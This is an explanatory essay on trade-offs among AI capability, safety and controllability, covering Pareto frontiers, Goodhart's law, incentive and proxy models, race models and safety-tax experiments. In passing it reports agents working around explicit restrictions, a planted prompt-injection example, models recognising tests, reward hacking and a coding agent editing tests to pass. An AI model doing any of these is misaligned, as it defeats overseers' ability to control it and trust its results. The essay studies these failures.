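# Trade-offs among capability, safety and controllability in AI development

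## Capability, safety and controllability, and what a trade-off is

Companies that build artificial intelligence generally want a system to be good at its tasks (capability), to avoid causing harm (safety), and to be something people can direct and stop (controllability). Researchers disagree about whether strongly prioritizing one of these goals makes the others harder to achieve. Some think this is unavoidable, others think a safer system is usually more useful too, and many think it depends on the training method and how researchers measure the result.

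### The three goals

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a file store. Suppose a company asks one to delete customer records more than ten years old.

Capability is how well a system performs the tasks people give it. Here it depends on whether the agent finds the right records and deletes them without breaking the database. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, or by counting completed work.

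Safety is how well a system avoids causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or through its own unwanted conduct. If one of the records contains an instruction, planted by an outsider, to email the whole customer list to a stranger, a safe agent does not send the list.

Controllability is how far people can direct, observe, correct and stop a system. For example, an employee might notice that the agent has opened the wrong folder and tell it to stop. The employee has control if the agent stops at once and its log shows what it had already deleted. Controllability includes instruction following and monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour from what they can see of it, such as its written reasoning.

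Usage varies, most of all for "control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) uses it for how steady and deliberate the agent's own actions are, so an agent that heads straight for its goal has high control even if nobody can stop it. The definition in *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) is closer to everyday use. It requires that people can interrupt, override, redirect or constrain the system while it runs, and that the system stays as useful as before when nobody does.

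### How the goals come apart

A system can be safe simply because it is weak. For example, a model that cannot write working code cannot write a computer virus. Developers can use such a limitation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the argument that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. It also includes a more demanding argument for a system that could cause serious harm, which is that the developer restricts the system and nobody will modify it to lift the restriction or steal its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). The argument from weakness is much simpler, but it no longer holds once the model is capable enough to cause serious harm. Safety can then fall as capability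 rises, even though the model is no more inclined to do harm.

Limited capability does not guarantee safety either. Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that very incompetent systems are dangerous because they fail at duties people rely on them for. For example, a program that miscalculates drug doses hurts patients. Those hazards are at least familiar, whereas a system more capable than its makers can reach a goal in ways they did not foresee.

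A model can also cause harm by obeying the wrong people. Casper and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that attackers misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. The model was capable, and it did much of what the attackers wanted.

Training a model to behave well does not ensure that anyone can control it. Li and colleagues built a test of 900 tasks, each pairing a job with an explicit restriction, and counted how often an agent carried on regardless. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 63% of them, and publicly available safety add-ons reduced the figure only to 58% or 59%. In many failures the agent acknowledged the restriction, added some words of caution and then made progress towards the forbidden result by another route. Because Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with techniques for tricking models,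 the 63% is not the rate at which agents ignore a plain order to stop during ordinary office work. A task such as extracting a hidden prompt also tests safety about as much as controllability, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model. Still, an agent that acknowledges a restriction while working around it illustrates how a model can be polite without being controllable.

A single score can hide all of this. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) divides agent safety into competence (the agent did the task), restraint (it stayed within the authority it had) and resistance (it rejected control by an attacker). The paper criticizes the usual tests for recording only whether the agent refused or complied. If an agent is asked to delete ten-year-old records and also deletes nine-year-old ones, it gets the same mark for complying as an agent that deleted only the ten-year-old records.

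### The Pareto frontier

Whether one goal costs another depends on what else the developer could have built. Economists and engineers have a standard tool for this, which takes its name from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. Here are four invented models, with scores out of 100:

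| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| Q | 70 | 75 | Yes |
| R | 65 | 70 | No: Q beats it on both |
| S | 60 | 85 | Yes |

A developer that moves from R to Q gains five points on each goal without giving anything up. Moving from Q to P is a trade-off between ten points of capability and fifteen of safety. We can't choose among P, Q and S from the table alone, because the choice depends on how much whoever is choosing values a point of safety.

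Suppose the developer goes straight from R to P, although Q was available and would have improved both capability and safety. Capability rises by 15 and safety falls by 10, so the developer may well conclude, wrongly, that raising capability required giving up some safety. Developers below the frontier have options that improve both, but they can't find this out just by comparing their models before and after a change.

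The frontier also moves. A new training method might yield a model at (82, 78), which would dominate both P and Q and leave only itself and S on the frontier. The two-column table also leaves out controllability. If R were by far the easiest of the four models to stop, moving from R to Q would sacrifice controllability, but anyone who hadn't measured it would see no trade-off.

*SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, applies the frontier to capability and alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend. It proposes dividing the gain in quality since the start by the alignment lost along the way. For example, with invented numbers, a gain of 10 points and a loss of 0.2 give a ratio of 50, while the same gain with a loss of 0.5 gives 20. The ratio is useful for comparing two methods that both reduce alignment, but it does not show whether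 the loss was necessary. It is also undefined when the loss is zero, the case a sceptic about trade-offs would most like to see.

### Three channels of crowding out

Crowding out happens when a gain on one goal causes a loss on another. It can occur through budgets, training or measurement, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

Capability work could most obviously crowd out safety work by competing for the same budget. Money, computing power and staff are limited, and an engineer who spends the week tuning a coding model does not spend it testing the model for misuse. Casper and colleagues state that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, which is consistent with crowding out but does not establish it. They report that revenue from frontier models (the most capable ones) grew by more than 400% in a year. A company whose revenue grows that fast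 can spend far more on safety in dollars while cutting safety's share of the budget. Evidence of crowding out would have to show that safety work received fewer resources than it would have if capability work had stayed small.

Training for one property can affect another because all training adjusts the same set of weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards, may improve a model's planning while unintentionally making it less reliable at refusing harmful requests. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) hypothesizes that this is why explicit reasoning sometimes made agents less safe. A bigger budget would not fix this problem, but a different training method might. Training for safety can also reduce capability. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax and have measured it in experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that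 developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when the tax is low, counting both engineering difficulty and lost capability.

If managers see a capability score every morning but a safety review only twice a year, staff will tend to shift their effort towards raising the score, even when money is plentiful and capability and safety don't interfere with each other inside the model. This is called effort substitution. Discussions of it nearly always cite two laws from the 1970s, usually in looser forms than the originals.

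Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank's research found a stable statistical relationship between the public's demand for money and incomes and interest rates, which the Bank cited as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, but still held for a narrower one. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, almost always most severely for the measure the central bank preferred. He turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, saying that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. He attributes the British breakdown to banks that, newly free to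 compete, offered deposit rates so high that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, set out his law in a 1976 paper. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, police departments were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed, because every confession improved the figures.

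Goodhart's law describes a loss of information, in which an indicator still moves but no longer reflects much about the thing behind it. Campbell's law adds damage to the work itself, which is the part that amounts to crowding out. If an AI company rewarded its staff for scores on a safety benchmark, the scores might stop predicting safe conduct, and the safety team might neglect every hazard the benchmark left out. Proofs about proxies, the measurable stand-ins for goals that can't be fully measured, give conditions under which such losses must occur.

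### The main positions

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) takes an extreme version of the view that the trade-off is inherent. It argues that if n is a system's capability in bits, perfectly safe policies make up a fraction 2^(−2^n) of all possible policies, which is one in 16 when n is 2 and one in 65,536 when n is 4. This is less alarming than it looks, because the same arithmetic applies to any exact specification. Of all the rules that sort four-bit numbers into two classes, exactly one in 65,536 picks out the even numbers, and a training process can find it easily because training does not draw rules at random. The paper also contains a theorem that, at high capability, the adjustments that improve capability generally work against safety. The reasoning is that capability rewards broad patterns while safety consists of sharp, arbitrary exceptions, and learning the broad patterns blurs those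 exceptions. This depends heavily on the exceptions being arbitrary. "Do no more than the user authorised" is a broad pattern too, and a model that generalises well might learn it better than a weaker one.

Li and colleagues do not go that far. They accept that stronger control may block harmless actions, cause needless refusals and call in humans too often, but they think these drawbacks are justified where a failure would be serious.

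The case that the goals support each other is largely about adoption. According to Casper and colleagues, worries about reliability and security are among the main things holding back the use of AI agents, which makes progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". It is plausible that more people will buy a safer agent, but this does not show that the agent scores higher on its tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo come closer to a technical argument, using a toy world in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding pits. An agent that wanders less strays less often from the successful path, so it falls into fewer pits. Their argument applies to grids where the agent is likely to succeed anyway. It also concerns how steadily the agent follows its own course, which would not help if that course led to harm.

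The remaining view is that the relation depends on the method and the measure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, finds capability and safety only partially correlated, and reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* found a trade-off between safety and usefulness across the models it compared, though one large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, mostly avoided it. *ReSI* (2026) applies one method of safety training to four models. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Qwen's rate of compliance rose from 96.0% to 98.8% and DeepSeek's rose too, while the other two models each lost 2.8 points. On a test of hard science questions, three of the four held steady or improved, and Ministral did worse. All four scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on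 following instructions. These are single runs, so a difference of a point or two may be noise, but a test of Qwen alone would have supported a different conclusion from a test of Ministral alone.

### Evidence that could decide between them

If the trade-off is inherent, gains on one goal should keep causing losses on the others, however good the methods get. A well-measured case of a developer improving on two goals at once would therefore be strong evidence against an inherent trade-off, provided the developer started from the best model available and not from a dominated one like R. That evidence would apply only at the level of capability tested, since *The Alignment Trap* makes its claim about high capability. If the result changes from a gain to a loss when experimenters use a different method on the same model, the relation depends on the method.

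Safety is hard to measure well. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that capability research shows what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. A safety score therefore depends partly on how hard the testers tried, and an apparent gain without a trade-off may mean only that nobody has found the failure yet. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Casper and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, decided for this reason that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment. If more capable models recognise tests more often, their safety scores will be inflated, and capability and safety will appear to rise together whether or not they do.

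Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, but the assumptions themselves remain open to dispute. Experiments that train a model for one goal and measure the others come closest to showing a causal trade-off within the model's weights. Comparisons across released models cover many more systems, but the companies behind them differ in budget, data and timing as well as in priorities. The best evidence on how measuring one goal draws effort away from others comes from schools, hospitals and factories where managers rewarded a measured result and researchers checked what happened to everything else. Accident inquiries can trace a neglected hazard back through years of decisions, but they leave out companies that neglected the same hazard without having an accident. The evidence that would settle how far the goals compete for money and staff is in AI companies' own records of who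 worked on what, and outsiders see little of that.

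## What formal models predict when one measure is pushed

Any formal model of crowding out needs an assumption about what the goals compete for. In the economics of incentives, they compete for a worker's time; in one influential AI model, for a limited resource in the world; and in models of technology races, for a developer's lead over its rivals. In all of these, pushing one measure can damage whatever that measure leaves out. But fairly small changes in the assumptions remove the damage or turn it into a benefit, so what the models predict for AI development depends heavily on which assumptions fit it.

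### Two tasks that share one pool of effort

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. Its main example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

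In the simplest model, a teacher divides the working week between drill, which raises test scores, and discussion, which nobody measures. An hour of each is equally tiring, so the teacher cares only about the total hours worked. On a flat salary, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer either activity and can split the time as the school asks. If the school adds a bonus tied to test scores, however small, each hour moved from discussion to drill earns the teacher more money for no extra effort, so the teacher drops discussion entirely.

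Suppose, with invented numbers, that each activity is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. On a flat salary the teacher works 40 hours, 20 on each activity, and the total value is about 8.9. With the bonus the teacher works 50 hours, all on drill, and the total value falls to about 7.1. Matching the original value with drill alone would take 80 hours.

This is why weak incentives can be optimal. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best by paying a fixed wage even when one task has a good, objective measure and the worker responds strongly to pay. But a fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, for example out of professional pride.

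If the employer can measure the second task only imprecisely, it still has to weaken the incentive on the first. Both tasks must pay about the same per hour, or the worker will drop the one that pays less. But a noisy measure makes part of the worker's income random, and a risk-averse worker wants compensation for that. The compensation rises with the variance of the noise and the square of the pay rate. So the noisier the measure of discussion, the less the school can afford to pay for drill, however accurate the tests are.

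The result reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers it. Suppose a worker gets 6 points of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, with x units on the first and y on the second. If the tasks are substitutes, suppose the cost of effort is (x² + y² + xy)/2. The worker then chooses 4 units of each, and a bonus of 3 points per unit on the first task changes this to 8 and 2. If they are complements, with cost (x² + y² − xy)/2, the worker starts at 12 and 12, and the same bonus raises effort to 16 on the first task and 14 on the second, even though the second is unmeasured and earns no bonus.

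An AI company probably has some tasks that are substitutes and others that are complements. Tuning a model and testing it for misuse are substitutes, because they compete for the same engineer's time. Improving an agent's performance and making it easier to monitor can be complements, because better logs help an engineer find out why the agent keeps failing at its tasks and also help other people see what it did. A company that rewarded only task scores might therefore lose safety testing but still gain some monitorability.

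Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can restrict a competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. A company that can't measure safety work well could, for example, forbid any release until the safety team approves it, rather than pay a safety bonus. They also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones. For an AI company, that would mean separate capability and safety teams on different pay schemes, though separating the staff would not reduce interference inside the model.

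Field experiments in schools, hospitals and factories have tested the prediction on people. Unlike a human employee, a model in training receives no salary and has no leisure to give up.

### A trained model as the worker

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, nevertheless apply the multitask model to AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the person who set it wanted. Their agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among many qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They treat the agent as if it maximised a mixture of the reward and the designer's real priorities, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the reward. If the designer values a quality at w, the agent weights it at (1 − λ)w when nobody measures it, and at λr + (1 − λ)w when the evaluation rewards it at rate r. Wang and Huang prove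 that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than the designer wants and usually gets less.

For example, suppose the designer values two qualities equally at 1, the reward on the first is 1, λ is one half, and returns follow a square root, as in the school example. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5, so it puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, while the designer would have chosen 50%.

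That comparison is with an ideal division of the same budget, which limits what the result can show about trade-offs. Suppose better training triples the budget from 100 units to 300. The unmeasured quality still gets only 20%, but that is now 60 units, more than the 50 it would have had under the ideal division of the old budget. A developer could therefore see capability and safety both rise from one model to the next even if Wang and Huang's proposition is true. Their proof also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for any other, which rules out complements. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but the distortion in that equilibrium is close to zero when λ is close to zero.

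Their second result concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds a quality to check (did the agent use it correctly?), and each pair of tools can add another (did the agent pass the right output from one to the other?). If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. As tools are added, coverage tends to zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. I think the weak point is the assumption that each quality needs its own check. For example, a single rule that customer data must never leave the company covers every combination of tools that ends in an email.

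### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad the neglect can get, assuming very little about how the AI works. It describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible level. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so they cannot all be high at once.

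The person gives a robot (meaning any AI agent) a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

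That might be tolerable, since a world with a few attributes at their minimum could still be a good one. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it isn't. Choose any level of total value, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push the total down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
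- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition can fail. Suppose there are two attributes, the total value is their sum, and the sum can't exceed 10. A robot that pushes only the first attribute can reach (1,000, −990) and the total is still 10, because each unit gained in the first takes away only one unit of the second. A loss is guaranteed only if each additional unit of the first attribute takes away more of the second than the unit before it did.

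Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table below gives illustrative arithmetic for this example, with every attribute kept at zero or above.

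| State | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The second row is the best state the constraint allows. Maximising the proxy from there lowers total value from 20 to 14.14. If a system starts in the first row, total value rises at first, but that gain is gone by the time the proxy reaches 14. Raising the proxy by the final 0.14 points lowers total value by another 1.86. Designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

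The attributes have to stay non-negative here because squares grow again below zero, so lowering a negative attribute would use up resources instead of freeing them. The floor at zero also limits the damage, since even a proxy containing revenue alone leads to (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total of 10. The value can become arbitrarily low only if attributes can fall without limit. For example, suppose the value is a + b, the feasible states are those where e^a + e^b is at most 2, and the proxy is a. Starting from (0, 0), maximizing the proxy raises a by less than 0.7, but the total falls to about −9.3 if b can fall to −10, and to about −999.3 if b can fall to −1,000.

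In AI development, a safety score usually has a floor, since a model can't comply with more than 100% of harmful requests, but the consequences of complying can get much worse before they reach a limit. The assumption of a fixed resource constraint is more doubtful. A wasteful system at (3, 3, 3, 3) has a total of 12, and maximising only the first two attributes still raises its total to 14.14. If a new training method raises the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to 400, the same narrow proxy produces a total of 28.28, which is more than the old optimum of 20 but well below the 40 that the new method could have achieved. The formal model is therefore better evidence that a narrow proxy wastes potential than that each new release will be worse than the last. Developers can also stop training before the proxy reaches its maximum, although they need to know something about what the proxy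 omits to stop at the right moment.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent the loss. One is to have the robot's instructions cover every attribute, so that it improves those in the proxy and holds the rest at their present levels. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in total value. They concede that this is hard to do when there are many attributes and some are unknown.

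The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy much of some omitted attribute before the first check for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. The added assumption is that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as gains in the proxy require.

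With an efficient robot, small steps are sure to help if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resource that increase uses. In the recommendation example, it equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so the designers chose the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop.

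Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. At each step the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with a total of 18. Trading well-being for engagement then gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

These requirements are hard for an AI developer to meet. Someone has to know which attribute currently matters most, but the designers may have left it out because they couldn't measure it. People also have to react faster than the system changes things, and the system must not obstruct the updates. The last two requirements are forms of controllability. If increasing capability makes a system harder to correct, it also removes the remedy for the other losses.

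### Different ways for a measure to fail

A proxy that omits nothing can still go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell whether she likes vegetables or chooses them for her health, so it may learn to value a means as if it were an end.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much damage an error in a proxy can do. With illustrative numbers, an agent starts in a waiting state worth 0, which it has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. It then passes through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth 20, and returns to the start. The proxy is wrong only about the intermediate state, which it scores at +1 because people are pleased to see the agent get there. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal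 averages about 0.21 per step on the proxy, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 1. Training on the proxy therefore favours staying there, which has a true value of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The theorem covers only this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever a goal is hard to revisit and an intermediate state on the way to it is easy to stay in.

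David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, separates four mechanisms:

| Variant | What goes wrong | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The best of 50 versions of a model on a benchmark scores lower on fresh questions |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones | Longer answers are often better, but a model trained hard on length writes pages of padding |
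| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure does not change the goal | Careful answers often contain caveats, so developers train a model to add caveats and it is no more careful |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the measure | A coding agent edits the tests so that its faulty program passes |

The recommendation system is an extremal case, since revenue and total value rise together at first and later diverge. The three-state example is closest to the causal kind. It matters which kind a developer faces, because fresh test questions correct for luck but don't stop an agent from editing the tests.

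### How many proxies are enough

An obvious response to the failings of one proxy is to use many. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask how many a developer would need. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well a model's performance on examples carries over to new ones. Each proxy consists of a way to score errors, a set of situations and a pass mark. For a self-driving car, one proxy might compare the car with human drivers on ordinary roads, and another might count collisions in rare emergencies. If the developer averaged the two scores, slightly smoother driving on wide roads could offset a worse response to a child in the street. Separate pass marks prevent this because a model gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement.

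Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the intended behaviour as a large population of requirements, from which testers draw a random sample. A model that is already finished can be tested with a manageable number of them. For example, testers may want to rule out a model that misses more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the researchers' formula, if testers draw 120 requirements and try 35 examples of each, a model that bad has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Lowering the limit from 5% of requirements to 1% takes 600 requirements. Estimating how much worse the model does on the whole population than on its training requirements takes more requirements. Halving the error in that estimate takes about four times as many, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can generally do better.

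They leave open how many proxies a developer must train on before the model also satisfies requirements it wasn't trained on. They offer a training method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements a model is failing, and they prove that it satisfies all the training requirements. But the proof assumes that some single model satisfies nearly every requirement by a margin. People disagree about whether such a model exists when the requirements include both high capability and high safety.

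The testing guarantees hold only for the population of requirements that somebody wrote down, and a thousand near-copies of one requirement add very little. A developer that uses the results to choose between models has to test the chosen model again on a new sample. Even a model that meets 99% of the requirements may fail the one needed to prevent a disaster.

### Races between developers

Competition can lead developers to reduce safety even when they measure safety perfectly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0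 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

When n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds d to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

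In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. When everything is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and the lead may be small. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that a team can be more cautious when it learns that a rival is far behind, but less cautious when it learns that the rival is close behind.

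The model's teams each make one choice in a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release models every few months, watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this continuing adjustment in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up. They study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safe level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

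If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains from holding back. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, and the difference comes from timing. In a race with a single choice, a team uses information to judge how much safety it has to give up. In a continuing race, a firm can also use it to respond when its rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

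*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also disagrees about high risk. In its model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a firm delays, because the firm suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it. The decision depends on whether the firm's own restraint reduces the danger. A firm that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless gains no safety by stopping, but one of only two firms can gain a lot if its rival will also pause.

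Models also give different results for how the number of competitors affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most mental work. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms puts more of it into speed and makes the result more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Yet *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness, and that the danger comes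 from having at least two. In that model, all players share an unknown threshold beyond which the activity threatens them all, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable. Merging AI companies would reduce risk in the first model, but in the second it might increase risk unless only one company remained.

Most of these models assume a race for a large prize at the end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn profits throughout, but until a disaster those profits depend only on the firms' capabilities. Real AI companies compete for customers, and a customer who loses data because of an unsafe AI agent can switch supplier. To the extent that customers notice and punish unsafe behaviour, safety helps a company in the race, and the basic trade-off in these models weakens.

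### Whether cheaper safety invites more risk

Suppose researchers halve the cost of making models safer. A developer could keep performance the same and have a lower risk, or it could spend the saving on more performance, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Suppose also that the percentage risk of a serious accident equals a model's performance divided by the quality of its safeguards. With both at 10, the risk is 1%. Doubling the quality of the safeguards cuts the risk to 0.5%. If the developer then doubles performance, the risk returns to 1%. If it triples performance, the risk rises to 1.5%, which is higher than before the improvement.

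The race model of Armstrong and colleagues rules this out because it assigns each team's capability at random. In that model, halving the speed lost to safety would have the same effect as doubling μ, and would cut the two hostile teams' chance of disaster from 50% to zero. The argument therefore requires a developer that can choose its performance and whose risk rises with that performance. This describes AI developers much better than randomly assigned capability does.

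In other models, the effect is possible but not inevitable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a different kind of saving, cheaper computing power, lowers safety only if the effort needed to make a system safe grows enough with its performance. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always speed up the race, but they reduce the danger when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. A cheaper safety method frees resources, so it might well have the same effects. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety favours restraint, but that a race remains possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as development.

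A developer that halves its safety costs will probably end up safer if it has few rivals and its next model needs only slightly stronger safeguards than the last. If every increase in performance requires much more safety work, the next model can use up the savings.

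## Experiments that train for safety or capability and measure the other

The most direct way to test for a trade-off between safety and capability in a model is to train it for one and measure the other before and after. Researchers have tested how safety training affects reasoning and how reasoning training affects safety. Some found large losses, some found none, and a few found gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data, the training method and the tests.

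### The before-and-after design

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models (models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer), defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. A model whose score falls from 63% to 56% has a safety tax of 7 percentage points.

Counting gains as zero can inflate the average tax when scores are noisy. Suppose safety training has no real effect on two models, but by chance one scores 2 points lower afterwards and the other 2 points higher. Their taxes are 2 and 0, which average to 1 point. It is safer to report the signed differences, which average to zero in this example.

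Because researchers test the same model twice, differences between companies can't explain a loss, though a better method might still have avoided it.

### Early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic examined whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones. They mainly used a prompt rather than safety training, placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task. On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing the format of the questions altered scores by much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

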